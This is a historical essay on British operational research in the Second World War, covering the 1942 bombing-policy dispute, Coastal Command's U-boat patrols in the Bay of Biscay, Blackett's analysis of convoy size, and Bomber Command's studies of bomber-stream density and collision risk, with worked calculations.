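The RAF had already adopted the policy on 14 February, six weeks before the minute, when the Air Staff directed Bomber Command to focus on the morale of the enemy civil population, especially industrial workers. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the Secretary of State for Air, and Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, needed to defend that policy against the Navy and Parliament. They told Churchill they found Cherwell's calculations "simple, clear and convincing", then listed four conditions. Factories had to deliver the bombers, each bomber had to survive 13 or 14 sorties, half of the bombs had to hit their targets, and nobody was to divert the force to other work. Tizard doubted the first three, and the Admiralty was asking Churchill to refuse the fourth.

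Cherwell also sent his section's work to Churchill as personal minutes, often with a recommendation or a draft for Churchill to sign, according to the catalogue of his papers by the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024). Operational research sections, by contrast, usually had to convince a commander whose staff knew the operations well. Churchill had less opportunity to test the figures, and he had already sent the minute to his colleagues when Tizard's objections reached him.

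The Air Ministry checked Cherwell's tonnage against an estimate by Air Marshal Tedder. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough to do decisive damage. But comparing two forecasts could not show whether either was right about how Germans would react.

Tizard accepted the bombing policy in *Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard* (1942), addressed to the minister, Sinclair, but said it could succeed only on a much larger scale. Sinclair (1942) agreed in *Letter, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Henry Tizard, 30/4/42*, and added that bombing combined with other operations could already make an important contribution. They still differed, mainly over how many aircraft to give Bomber Command in the meantime.

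The Cabinet asked a High Court judge, Sir John Singleton, to weigh the competing views. He reported on 20 May that he doubted Germany would stand 12 to 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia could hold it on land. Tizard had made the same reservation about Russia, but Singleton's answer let the campaign go on. By November the claim was more modest. *An estimate of the effect of an Anglo-American bomber offensive against Germany (1942)* concluded that 4,000 to 6,000 bombers by 1944 would weaken Germany enough to make it practicable to invade the Continent.

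### Hull, Birmingham and Germany

The best evidence on morale came from Hull and Birmingham, the two British towns that Cherwell had cited. The scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman finished their survey of the towns on 8 April, about a week after he had written. They found anxiety among people who had been through the raids, but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town. The survey had already given Cherwell information on the damage to houses, but its findings on morale did not support his conclusion.

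Bombing up to the end of 1942 had little effect on German war production or morale. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied Germany in 1945, estimated that bombing had made about 7.5 million people homeless by the end of the war. Cherwell had predicted about three times as many, two years earlier and with far less bombing. The survey found that many Germans had lost hope of victory but kept working as long as they had the means. The British Bombing Survey Unit, with which Zuckerman worked, also judged that the attack on morale had failed.

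The American survey's verdict that Allied air power was "decisive in the war in Western Europe" also covered the defeat of the German air force and the air war at sea, so it does not show that Cherwell's minute was right. Cherwell could still have objected that nobody had tested his calculation, because Bomber Command never had the 10,000 aircraft on the schedule he set. But Tizard had criticised the calculation on this ground before the campaign was properly under way.

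### Counting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay

Most U-boats bound for the Atlantic sailed from French ports and crossed the Bay of Biscay, where each had to surface for several hours to charge its batteries. Coastal Command patrolled the Bay to catch them. Its opponents, who included the leaders of Bomber Command, regarded this as a waste of long-range aircraft. Williams answered them in two reports, in March and October 1942, with what his section called the density theory. As the Air Ministry's official history sets it out, the number of sightings u is the area that the aircraft sweep, A, multiplied by the number of surfaced U-boats per unit of area, D:

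u = A × D

The area swept is the aircraft's average speed a, times the hours flown h, times the width of sea that they effectively search, S:

A = a × h × S

If crews spotted every surfaced boat within a range R on either side, S would be 2R. In practice, crews missed some boats through inattention, and other boats dived before they were seen, so S was smaller. The ratio S/2R measured how well the search worked.

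In an invented example, eight U-boats are crossing a patrol area of 40,000 square miles at any moment, and each is surfaced for a quarter of the time. On average, two boats are on the surface, so D is one boat per 20,000 square miles. The aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour, or 120,000 miles. If they saw every surfaced boat within five miles on either side, they would sweep 1.2 million square miles and make 60 sightings. They report 12, so the effective width is 2 miles, a fifth of the ideal 10.

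Suppose they fly the same hours the next month and report only six sightings. By the theory, S × D has halved, but either S or D could have changed. The boats may be spending less time on the surface, or they may be getting better warning of the aircraft. The Admiralty could estimate the traffic from radio bearings and from the rhythm of U-boat operations, and the section believed it sometimes knew the density in the Bay to within about 20 per cent. The section could also compare aircraft with different equipment. If crews searching by eye still saw as many boats as before while radar crews saw fewer, the enemy had probably found a way to counter the radar.

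Williams's March report showed that aircraft had attacked each U-boat about four times a year even in 1941. According to the official history, he argued that a 10 per cent increase in the efficiency of attack would be enough to stop U-boat operations. This makes sense only if he meant ten more sinkings in every hundred attacks. If 2 per cent of attacks sink the boat, a boat attacked four times a year has about an 8 per cent chance of being sunk that year. If 12 per cent do, the chance is about 40 per cent, and few navies could replace boats and crews at that rate. In his October report, Williams calculated the force needed to attack every boat once on each crossing, and stressed how economical this would be if the aircraft had long range and good radar.

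### Slide-rule strategy

In the summer of 1942 the Leigh Light, an airborne searchlight used with radar, made night crossings so dangerous that U-boats began to surface by day. That autumn the Germans fitted U-boats with a receiver that detected the aircraft's radar early enough for them to dive. Coastal Command's patrols were less effective all winter, and they made their fewest sightings in January 1943, although U-boat traffic was heavy. Early in 1943 a few squadrons received a new radar with a 10-centimetre wavelength, which the receivers could not detect.

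The argument over aircraft came to a head in March, in Churchill's Anti-U-Boat Committee. Weapons and Warfare has an unsigned account of it. Drawing on Williams's calculations, the Admiralty asked for 190 more long-range bombers. During the dispute it revised this to 175 if the Germans could detect the new radar, and 55 if they could not. Admiral Harold Stark, the senior American naval officer in London, presented a separate plan by Raushenbush, an analyst on his staff. Both plans called for 260 aircraft in all, but the Americans wanted a four-month offensive and the Admiralty a twelve-month one. Since both calculations presumably relied on Coastal Command's sighting records, their agreement on 260 was not strong evidence that the figure was right.

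Portal objected to moving bombers on the basis of "a theoretical calculation", although a year earlier his own service had welcomed one by Cherwell that was no less theoretical.

The case for putting the aircraft over convoys instead rested on firmer data. Coastal Command's scientists counted 75 ships lost in 43 days when convoys under attack had no air cover, and 24 in 38 days when they had it, against U-boat packs of similar size. At the first rate, the convoys would have lost about 66 ships in the 38 days, so the aircraft had saved some 42 (the official history says 43). Allowing also for the U-boats that aircraft sank, the scientists estimated that an aircraft saved 16 ships in an average life of 40 sorties. On Cherwell's figures, a bomber would make 4,000 to 8,000 Germans homeless before it was lost. The committee had no common unit for comparing the two, and only the estimate of ships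 saved came from counting past results.

Air Marshal Sir John Slessor, who had taken over Coastal Command in February, wanted convoys to come first. He was also angry that the Admiralty had not consulted him, and called its paper "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind". Although his own paper on convoys and the Bay had used calculations at length, he told the committee on 4 April that nobody could forecast the result of a battle "by doing sums", because leadership, morale, courage and skill did not fit into a formula.

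Churchill would not move aircraft to the Bay from the convoys or from the bombing of Germany, though he thought that sinking even three or four U-boats a month there would be very important. According to the official history, Slessor decided to strengthen the patrols within those limits. Later in April he signed a telegram to Washington describing the Bay as the trunk of the U-boat menace and asking for 72 American aircraft. Washington replied on 1 May that there were none to spare, and he never received them. When the new offensive began on 13 April, he had 131 aircraft, half the number in the two plans.

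### Results, April to October 1943

At first the patrols achieved little. In the second half of April, 81 U-boats crossed the patrol area, and aircrews made 36 sightings and 22 attacks, sinking one boat. They made about one attack for every four boats, far below the one per crossing in Williams's October report. But the surprise night attacks alarmed Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the German navy and its U-boats. On 27 April he ordered his crews to stay submerged at night in the Bay, and to fight back on the surface if aircraft caught them charging their batteries by day.

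| Period | What the U-boats did | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 30 April | Mostly surfaced at night | 1 of 81 crossing |
| May to the first week of August | Surfaced by day and fought back | 28, and 22 damaged |
| August | Submerged by day from the 5th | None of 32 crossing |
| September | Submerged by day | 2 of 60 crossing |
| October | Submerged by day | 1 of 70 crossing |

The official history's figure of 28 includes boats attacked by aircraft from Gibraltar and North Africa, which may explain why Weapons and Warfare gives 26 sunk and 17 damaged for much the same period. If traffic stayed at the June level of about 60 boats a month throughout, Coastal Command sank about one in seven of the boats that crossed. From August to October it sank fewer than one in fifty.

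Over the summer the share of daylight sightings that led to a sinking rose from 9 per cent to about 20. Part of the rise may have come from spacing the depth charges in each stick 100 feet apart instead of 36, as the section had advised and the Command had agreed to do in March. The scientists had calculated that this would raise the share of attacks that sank a boat from 19 to 26 per cent.

From mid-June the U-boats sailed in groups of three to combine their gunfire. The scientists concluded, against expectation, that three boats were no more dangerous to attack than one. They had very little data, since U-boats probably shot down no more than 25 aircraft in the three months.

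According to the official history, these results "fully justified" the section's support for the patrols. They did justify keeping aircraft over the Bay, but they are a poor test of the forecasts. Both plans relied on surprising boats at night with the new radar, and night sightings never reached the level the section had predicted. Most of the sinkings happened in daylight because Dönitz had changed his orders, which neither Williams nor Raushenbush had foreseen. He changed them out of fear of the night patrols, so the offensive deserves some credit for his mistake.

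Williams's section had also predicted that the Bay would decide the U-boat campaign, but the U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic convoy routes in May, before the Bay offensive reached its height. The historian John Terraine, in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Seek and Sink* (1992), argued that defending convoys was the best way to sink U-boats, because a boat had to come near the merchant ships sooner or later. A boat that crossed the Bay submerged to avoid the patrols moved slowly and had less time left to hunt, so patrols that sank almost nothing in the autumn may still have saved some merchant ships.

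Slessor told his committee in late May that events had confirmed the American calculation. In his 1946 foreword to Waddington's history of the section, he praised "strategy by slide-rule" and gave Blackett, Williams and their colleagues much of the credit for the victory in the Bay. In his memoirs ten years later, he complained again about the Admiralty's paper. He meant something different by the phrase each time. The scientists could measure how well patrols searched and how well crews aimed, and their advice on both was good. But D in the equation depended on the enemy's habits, which Dönitz changed in April and again in August.

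## Larger convoys, 1942 to 1943

During the dispute over patrol aircraft for the Bay of Biscay, Blackett's scientists at the Admiralty were working on a change that needed no new aircraft or warships. U-boats had sunk so many ships in the autumn of 1942 that the Navy could not safely wait for more air cover. The scientists looked for a quick change to how the Navy organised convoys, and recommended sailing the same merchant ships in fewer, larger groups.

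### Forty ships, and never more than sixty

The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It considered about 40 merchant ships the best size and did not allow more than 60, according to Weapons and Warfare, whose account draws on Blackett's.

In *Blackett's War*, a review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, the naval analyst McCue suspects that this came partly from the old fear of risking too many ships together, which had once made officers oppose convoys altogether. In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, a set of essays from the 1990s, the former Naval Staff historian David Waters (2023) recalls that the Admiralty began ocean convoys for merchant ships only in July 1917, after Prime Minister Lloyd George insisted.

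Larger convoys also faced practical objections. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter from a postwar American analysis, lists the main ones. Merchant ships in convoy kept radio silence and passed visual signals from ship to ship along the rows and columns, which worked badly in a big formation. A big convoy was harder to turn, and more ships might fall behind, where U-boats could easily sink them. The American analysts saw little sign that ships straggled more in larger convoys, probably because most stragglers had engine failures, which had nothing to do with convoy size.

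They took crowded ports more seriously. Suppose a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 days in port when they have 90, because more ships wait for berths and convoys leave less often. Each cycle then takes 30 days instead of 25, and the ship carries about a sixth less cargo in a year. If U-boats sink 2.5 per cent of ships per voyage in the small convoys and a third of that in the large ones, it takes about eight months for the fleet in large convoys to have enough extra surviving ships to carry as much each month as the fleet in small ones. The port delay is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out the crews and cargoes lost, but it shows that an officer could doubt the value of very large convoys without believing that they were easier to attack.

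The Admiralty also had a rough rule that a convoy of N merchant ships should have at least 3 + N/10 escort warships, which meant at least five for 20 ships and nine for 60. Nobody seemed to know where the rule came from. It rested on the assumption that convoys of every size would then lose about the same percentage of their ships.

Blackett pointed out that this assumption contradicted the preference for small convoys. Three convoys of 20 ships, with five escorts each, have 15 escorts in total. Under the rule, a single convoy of all 60 ships would be just as safe with only nine escorts, so it would be safer with all 15. An officer who trusted the rule had therefore already accepted, perhaps without realizing it, that merging convoys and their escorts made ships safer.

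### Two years of losses

Blackett's group divided the convoys of the previous two years into those with fewer than 40 ships and those with more.

| | Average size | Loss rate | Ships lost per convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller convoys | 32 | 2.5 per cent | 0.8 |
| Larger convoys | 54 | 1.1 per cent | 0.6 |

The last column is the first two multiplied together. The figures for size and loss rate come second-hand from Weapons and Warfare, which does not give the number of convoys in either group. They also show a larger fall in the loss rate than the argument the researchers later built on them predicts. If a large convoy loses the same number of ships as a small one, the rate for 54 ships should be 2.5 × 32/54, or about 1.5 per cent.

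Luck could explain the difference, because U-boats sank ships in clusters. *Convoys*, a US Navy table of arrivals in January 1943, covers 14 North Atlantic convoys, which averaged 33 ships and 6.9 escorts. U-boats sank 15 ships in these convoys, 14 of them in four slow westbound convoys.

If Blackett's larger group consisted of 50 convoys, or 2,700 ships, a loss rate of 1.1 per cent would mean 30 sinkings. A wolf pack that attacked a convoy in 1941 and 1942 sank five or six ships on average, so those 30 might have come from only five or six battles. Two more such battles would have raised the rate to 1.5 per cent. The Germans would have needed six or seven more, rather than two, to raise it to the smaller convoys' 2.5 per cent, so luck is a much weaker explanation for the whole gap than for part of it.

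The American analysts later did a similar but more detailed count. It covered 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943, each of which spent about a week in the area.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 per cent |
| 30 to 49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 per cent |
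| 50 to 69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 per cent |

The rates assume that each group's average was the middle of its range, and they leave out stragglers. Each convoy lost about one ship whatever its size. This count supports Blackett, though not entirely independently, since both counts cover the same ocean and probably share some months. It also continues into 1943 and has three size groups instead of two.

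Waters disputed the Naval Staff's loss statistics. He said they included ships that U-boats sank after their escort had left them, which made convoys look more dangerous than they were. He blamed a civilian scientific adviser, whom his editor identifies as Cherwell, for restoring this practice after Churchill had ended it. If Blackett's group used the same records, both of its rates were probably too high.

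### The argument in three parts

The comparison did not show why ships were safer in larger convoys. The group's explanation had three steps. U-boats are nearly as likely to find a small convoy as a large one. A U-boat's chance of then getting past the escorts depends on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once through, it sinks the same number of ships from a large or small convoy, because even a small one offers more targets than one U-boat can attack.

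Let F be the chance that a pack finds the convoy, U the number of U-boats in the pack, P the chance that each gets through, and S the number of ships each then sinks. For a convoy of N ships,

loss rate = (F × U × P × S) / N

If the number of ships sunk does not depend on convoy size, the loss rate is inversely proportional to convoy size, so doubling the convoy halves each ship's risk.

P stays the same only if the number of escorts grows in proportion to the convoy's perimeter. Merchant ships fill the convoy's area, and escorts guard its perimeter. When the number of ships doubles and the convoy keeps its shape, its area doubles but its perimeter grows only by a factor of 1.41, the square root of two. So 41 per cent more escorts can guard twice as many ships equally well.

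In this invented example, packs of five U-boats find 40 per cent of convoys. A 40-ship convoy has a 30-mile perimeter and six escorts. Half of the U-boats that find it get through, and each of those sinks one ship. A U-boat's chance of getting through is inversely proportional to the number of escorts per mile of perimeter.

| Convoy | Escorts | Perimeter | Chance of getting through | Ships sunk per voyage | Loss rate |
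|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ships | 6 | 30 miles | 50 per cent | 1.0 | 2.5 per cent |
| 80 ships, same six escorts | 6 | 42 miles | 71 per cent | 1.4 | 1.8 per cent |
| 80 ships, same escorts per mile | 8.5 | 42 miles | 50 per cent | 1.0 | 1.25 per cent |
| 80 ships, escorts of two convoys | 12 | 42 miles | 35 per cent | 0.7 | 0.9 per cent |

The third row shows the one-over-size law. Each ship is safer in the bigger convoy even if the Navy adds no escorts, as in the second row. If the Navy merges two 40-ship convoys and keeps both escorts, it loses 0.7 ships on average, compared with two if the convoys sail separately.

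### Do the steps hold?

The first step is false if one compares a convoy with a single ship. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* gives average sighting ranges of 6 miles for a single ship, 11 for a convoy of eight and 23 for a convoy of 64. The analysts assumed that a lookout could see a ship at 4 miles and its smoke at 24, and that each ship made smoke a tenth of the time. A single ship's average is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6 miles. (The middle figure looks low, since at least one of eight ships would be smoking 57 per cent of the time, which makes the average about 15 miles.)

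The range stops growing once at least one ship in the convoy is nearly always making smoke. With 40 ships, this happens 98.5 per cent of the time, so doubling the number adds almost nothing. Blackett's group was comparing convoys of 32 and 54 ships, so its claim was a good approximation for sightings by smoke.

U-boats also found convoys by sound, and they could hear larger convoys from farther away. For all the methods combined, the American analysts assumed that detection range grew as the cube root of the number of ships. U-boats would then find an 80-ship convoy 26 per cent more often than a 40-ship one, and the loss rate in the third row would be 1.6 per cent instead of 1.25. The larger convoy would still be much safer.

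The second step fits the American data less well. There is good evidence that more escorts meant fewer losses. In pack attacks during 1941 and 1942, each U-boat present sank an average of 0.88 ships when the convoy had one to four escorts, 0.75 when it had five to nine, and 0.34 when it had ten or more. But these figures don't measure the effect of escorts per mile. In the count of 114 convoys, the largest were about three times the size of the smallest but had almost the same number of escorts, so they had roughly 40 per cent fewer per mile of perimeter. By the group's reasoning, U-boats should have got through to the large convoys much more often, but these lost an average of 1.0 ships each and the small ones 0.9. One possible reason is that escorts sailed some distance outside the outer columns, so their perimeter grew more slowly than the convoy itself. The numbers are also small enough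 for chance to matter.

The reason for the third step lies in the range of a torpedo. Imagine a U-boat firing from 2,000 yards off the side of a large convoy, with torpedoes that run for 5,000 yards. In the remaining 3,000 yards each torpedo crosses about three columns of ships. If the ships are 140 yards long and follow each other at intervals of 800 yards, a torpedo fired at random hits something with a chance of

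1 − (1 − 140/800)³ ≈ 0.44

Four torpedoes should therefore score 1.76 hits, which the analysts estimated would sink 1 to 1.5 ships. A fourth column of ships might add slightly to the number of hits, but a tenth would add none because the torpedo would stop before reaching it.

Records of 39 pack attacks on convoys of 15 to 54 ships fit this law. The average U-boat sank between 0.7 and 1.1 ships, with no upward trend as convoys grew. The law does not hold for very small convoys. American submarines attacking Japanese shipping sank 0.23 ships per contact when a ship sailed alone and 1.07 when the convoy had ten, so losses rose with convoy size, though less than proportionally.

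A more serious doubt concerns U, the size of the pack. If the Navy halved the number of convoys, more U-boats could converge on each one they found. The American analysts calculated that a pack of ten on every contact would cancel the advantage of convoys over single ships. In 1941 and 1942 packs were about as large around small convoys as around big ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But in those years convoys of all sizes sailed in the same weeks, and the Germans could not know in advance how big a target would be. The records therefore do not show how Dönitz would have spread his boats if every convoy had been large, and he sometimes changed his tactics in response to the British, as he did in the Bay.

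### Some weeks of earnest argument

According to McCue, the Admiralty had assigned Blackett to measure how well warships and aircraft protected convoys, and he noticed the effect of convoy size while doing so. Nobody had asked him what size a convoy should be. Blackett wrote after the war that the operational research groups had found the really vital problems themselves.

Blackett expected the Admiralty to be reluctant, so his group spent several weeks collecting more evidence before he pressed the case. They went through the accounts of captured U-boat men, which he found very enlightening. Prisoners could describe things missing from the British records, such as what a captain did once he was among the merchant ships and why he stopped attacking. Blackett's story about prisoners and the depth setting is doubtful, but the case for larger convoys did not depend on prisoners' statements,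 which only supplemented the loss figures.

The theory came after the numbers. According to McCue, another analyst explained the result by comparing the convoy's area with its perimeter. Blackett did not settle his recommendation until he had also decided whether he would rather have his children in a large convoy or a small one if they had to cross the Atlantic. That was a fair test of whether he believed his own calculation, though it was not evidence about U-boats.

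Weapons and Warfare quotes him as saying that "some weeks of earnest argument" followed, and dates the new orders to the spring of 1943. It does not name the officers who argued against him. It was a bad time to ask them to put more ships in each convoy. In the first 20 days of March, U-boats sank more than half a million tons of shipping, and nearly two-thirds of the ships lost were in convoy. The Navy's official historian, Stephen Roskill, claimed that the Admiralty considered giving up convoys altogether. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, found no contemporary evidence of this, including in the minutes of the Cabinet's anti-U-boat committee.

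Blackett had some advantages over Williams and Raushenbush, who were asking for aircraft in the same weeks. The Admiralty could adopt larger convoys without taking anything from another service. It could go from 40 ships to 60 within its existing limit, watch the losses, and return to smaller convoys if they rose. Convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic.

### Appleyard's calculation and the records in the basement

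Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in the naval volunteer reserve, had attempted this kind of work 25 years earlier, during the First World War. He made a mathematical analysis of how to defend ships in convoy. The Admiralty printed it early in 1918, but nobody acted on it. Waters found it in the Admiralty's vaults after the Second World War and regards it as the first professional naval attempt at operational research.

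The 1918 papers in the same building also contained data on convoy size. According to Waters, convoys between England and Egypt that year lost ships at exactly twice the rate of convoys between England and America. The Mediterranean convoys averaged 7.5 ships and the Atlantic ones 15. He argues that Blackett's group would have found the law of convoy size within hours, early in 1942, if it had known about these records, instead of working through the complicated pack battles of 1941 and 1942.

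Waters's own experience suggests otherwise. He had the two loss rates for several years and could not explain them. He had never thought to work out the average size of the convoys until a physicist, W. E. Dawson, happened to mention that loss rate varies inversely with size. Blackett's group might have been quicker, but they too would first have had to suspect that size mattered. A single comparison also cannot establish a law, since the two routes differed in much besides convoy size. And U-boats had attacked convoys singly in 1918, so a sceptical officer in 1942 could have replied that the earlier figures did not apply to wolf packs.

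Waters also claims that naval commanders from the seventeenth century to the early nineteenth knew the value of large convoys and sailed them whenever they could. If so, the Admiralty's preference for small convoys was the more recent idea. But the practice shows only what those commanders believed, and they expected attacks from sailing ships rather than U-boats.

By a rough estimate, adopting larger convoys earlier would have saved 30 or 40 ships in the six months from August 1942 to January 1943, provided that the U-boat packs did not grow. By the American count, 94 convoys on the main North Atlantic routes carried 3,647 ships in that period, or 39 each, and lost 117. In convoys of 60, which the Admiralty already allowed, the same ships would have needed 61 sailings. At the same loss per convoy, U-boats would have sunk about 76 of them. If larger convoys were easier to find, in line with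 the cube-root rule, the figure is about 87.

### Who gets the credit for the fall in losses

McCue writes that after the Admiralty took Blackett's advice, "a dramatic reduction in the losses of convoyed ships ensued". Losses did fall, but it is hard to credit larger convoys with much of the reduction, because the orders came in the spring and the U-boats had left the North Atlantic convoy routes by the end of May. According to *Numbers are Essential*, a study of those three months, Allied forces destroyed forty U-boats in May after averaging fourteen a month since January. Historians have attributed the change to 10-centimetre radar, equipment on escorts that located U-boats from their radio signals, better training and tactics, and intelligence.

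The decisive convoy battle was fought over a convoy of ordinary size, and its size did not affect the outcome. ONS5 left Liverpool on 21 April with 42 ships. As many as 55 U-boats operated against it and sank 13 merchant ships, nearly a third of the convoy and far above either of Blackett's percentages. Seven U-boats were lost. Two groups of warships had come out to reinforce the escort, and thick fog hid the escorts from the U-boats, which the escorts could still find by radar. Dönitz counted the battle as a defeat and blamed the radar.

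After May there were few attacks in the North Atlantic, so it is hard to tell whether large convoys did better than small ones. The evidence for the law still comes from the records made before the change.

Convoy size also affects how much protection a given number of escorts and aircraft can provide. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* gives an example in which ten merchant ships and one escort become available every day, and aircraft can spend 12 hours a day over convoys. The Navy can send the merchant ships out in convoys of 30, 60 or 90.

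| | 30 ships | 60 ships | 90 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts per convoy | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Hours of air cover per convoy per day | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Relative risk from convoy size alone | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Relative risk from escorts | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Relative risk from air cover | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Overall | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Most of the gain comes from air cover, because with fewer convoys at sea, the same number of aircraft can spend more time with each one. The curve for air cover is the weakest part of the calculation, since the analysts sketched it from general reasoning and had one measured point to check it against. But if they were even roughly right, larger convoys produced some of the effect that historians credit to escorts and air cover after the spring of 1943, and counts of losses cannot separate the two causes.

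### Firing into the brown

The third step of the argument depended on attacks from close range, but the Navy knew that U-boats could also fire from farther away. A September 1940 paper by the Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Division examined what would happen if a U-boat stayed about 8,000 yards from the middle of a convoy and fired at the whole mass of ships. The British called this "browning", from the shooting term for firing into a flock without picking out a bird. The paper estimated that if a U-boat fired from just ahead of the side of a 45-ship convoy, 70 to 95 per cent of its torpedoes would hit a ship.

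German captains mostly did the opposite. The most successful, whom German propaganda celebrated as aces, slipped past the escorts and fired from close in, usually with an electric torpedo that left no trail of bubbles but had a range of only 5,500 yards. The Germans also had a steam-powered torpedo with a range of 13,000 yards. A U-boat firing one did not have to pass the escorts, and the torpedo could cross every column of the convoy.

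A large convoy is a better target for browning. A convoy with four times as many ships is twice as wide and twice as deep, so a U-boat captain looking from the side sees ships packed twice as densely along the horizon, and each torpedo is twice as likely to hit. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that a ship in the larger convoy, though half as vulnerable to U-boats attacking from close in, would be twice as vulnerable to browning.

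They tested the tactic with a computer simulation of SC107, a slow convoy of 42 merchant ships that a U-boat pack attacked in November 1942. They entered the ships' actual positions, lengths and spacing, and gave each torpedo a random error based on a postwar study of German accuracy. They also allowed for cargo, since a ship full of timber might survive several hits and one full of iron ore would sink after one. They first reproduced the real attacks of the first night. Then they placed two groups of eight U-boats on either side of the convoy, had each boat fire four torpedoes at the convoy's centre within about a minute, and ran the battle 100 times for each of several angles.

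| | Real attack, over four days | Simulated salvo |
|---|---|---|
| U-boats present | 14 | 16 |
| Torpedoes fired | 32 | 64 |
| Ships sunk | 15 | 29 |
| Ships sunk per U-boat | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| Ships sunk per torpedo | 0.47 | 0.45 |

A torpedo fired from a distance was no more likely to sink a ship than one fired from close in. The U-boats did better only because all of them fired. In the real battle three of the 14 never fired, and this was common. Lloyd and colleagues traced the patrols of ten U-boats from November 1942 to June 1943. The crews fired only 12 per cent of the torpedoes they took to sea, and brought 47 per cent home from packs that had attacked convoys.

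The comparison favours the salvo because it sets a real battle, with its confusion and missed chances, against a plan that every boat carries out as intended. The simulated escorts also do nothing until the torpedoes are running. Lloyd and colleagues defend this assumption for SC107, most of whose escorts lacked working radar, but it would have been a poor one by May 1943. They don't claim precision, and suggest that the tactic would have raised sinkings by at least some tens of per cent.

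The Germans never tried it. Dönitz wanted to direct convoy battles himself from shore and had rejected local commanders for groups of U-boats. Lloyd and colleagues add that nobody in Germany was analysing convoy tactics in this way, and that a service which honoured daring captains would have thought it cowardly to fire from a distance.

Whether browning was a good argument against large convoys depends on how often the U-boats attacked. The twofold increase in risk assumes that they make the same number of attacks however the Navy groups its ships. But combining four small convoys into one leaves them one convoy to find instead of four. If they found the large convoy as often as they had found each small one, they would make a quarter as many attacks and sink twice as many ships in each, so total losses would halve. The large convoy would be the worse choice only if it drew a pack more than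 twice the usual size.

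## Bomber Command's losses, 1942 to 1944

Reuben Smeed ran the part of Bomber Command's operational research section that studied losses. In July 1943 he explained the bomber stream to a new recruit, Freeman Dyson (1923–2020), a 19-year-old Cambridge student who later became a famous physicist. Smeed compared the stream to a convoy, because a bomber alone over Germany, like a ship alone in the Atlantic, ran a much higher risk than one in a crowd.

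Dyson wrote *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) from memory, some 60 years after the events, and made some errors. He dated the raid on the Ruhr dams two months too early and credited Blackett with inventing operational research sections, which had begun at Fighter Command. The RAF's official history covers several of the analyses he described, and its accounts of some of them differ from his.

### Fifty bombers an hour

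In 1941 German radar stations detected individual bombers as they crossed the coast, and a controller directed a night fighter to each one by radio. A controller could manage only about one interception at a time, so the number of bombers intercepted depended on how long they took to pass. Suppose each interception takes ten minutes. If 60 bombers cross a controller's area over an hour, his fighters can intercept six of them. If they all cross within ten minutes, his fighters can intercept only one, and each crew's risk of interception falls from one in ten to one in sixty.

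Soon after the section formed in September 1941, Bomber Command's Air Staff asked it whether concentrating the aircraft would reduce losses. The scientists compared losses on raids against similar targets in similar weather and found strong signs that it would. They recommended that at least 50 bombers an hour should reach the target on dark nights, and 80 when the moon was high. Headquarters ordered this "with some trepidation", according to the official history. In May and June 1942 the Command sent out three raids of about 1,000 bombers, and each lost a smaller share of its aircraft than earlier raids on the same target had suggested. That autumn an analysis of navigators' logs found that fighters intercepted more bombers when the stream was thinner. By the end of the war the Command was using densities ten times those the section had first proposed.

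### The fear of collision

Crews disliked flying so close together, and many tried to keep out of the stream. Over Germany they often saw other bombers narrowly miss them but almost never saw a fighter. Harris also worried about collisions before the first thousand-bomber raid, on Cologne, and asked the section for an immediate estimate of how many aircraft would collide if 1,000 an hour passed over the target. The scientists told him to expect no more than one collision an hour, and about five cases of a bomb from one aircraft hitting another.

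The analysts based the collision figure on the absence of any recorded collision on earlier raids. Collisions increase with the square of the concentration, because twice as many bombers each have twice as many others to hit. The official history doesn't give the numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the argument. Suppose the Command had flown 300 hours of raids at 100 aircraft an hour without a collision. If the true average were three collisions in that time, the chance of seeing none would be only 5 per cent by the Poisson formula, so the rate was probably below one in 100 hours. At ten times the concentration, the rate would be a hundred times as high, or at most one an hour.

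The weak point in the evidence on collisions was that two bombers could collide over Germany without anyone in England hearing of it. But when the scientists studied the Cologne raid afterwards, they found that only one aircraft had been lost in a collision.

In March 1943 the operational researchers again studied the risk of bombers being hit by bombs from aircraft above, because accidents were increasing as more aircraft crowded over the target. They estimated losses from the number of bombers that came home with bomb damage, the number expected in theory to be hit, and the share of hits that would strike something vital. They found that even on large, dense raids, no more than 0.1 per cent of sorties were lost to falling bombs. Headquarters sent the report to the groups, the formations that made up the Command. It calmed the crews, which made it easier for the Air Staff to insist on denser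 bomber streams.

Collisions were harder to measure, and Smeed told Dyson to become the Command's expert on them. Dyson began with a formula that physicists use for colliding particles:

collisions per bomber per hour = density of bombers × relative speed × mutual presentation area

The mutual presentation area is the zone around one bomber that the centre of another must enter for the two to touch. It is about four times the area of a bomber seen from above, because the zone is twice as long and twice as wide as the aircraft. A heavy bomber covered roughly 2,000 square feet, which makes the zone about 0.0003 of a square mile. Suppose that 600 bombers fly in a stream 150 miles long, 10 miles wide and 2 miles deep. There are then 0.2 bombers in each cubic mile. Dyson estimated from crew reports that weaving bombers moved up and down at about 40 miles an hour, so

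0.2 × 40 × 0.0003 = 0.0024 collisions per bomber per hour

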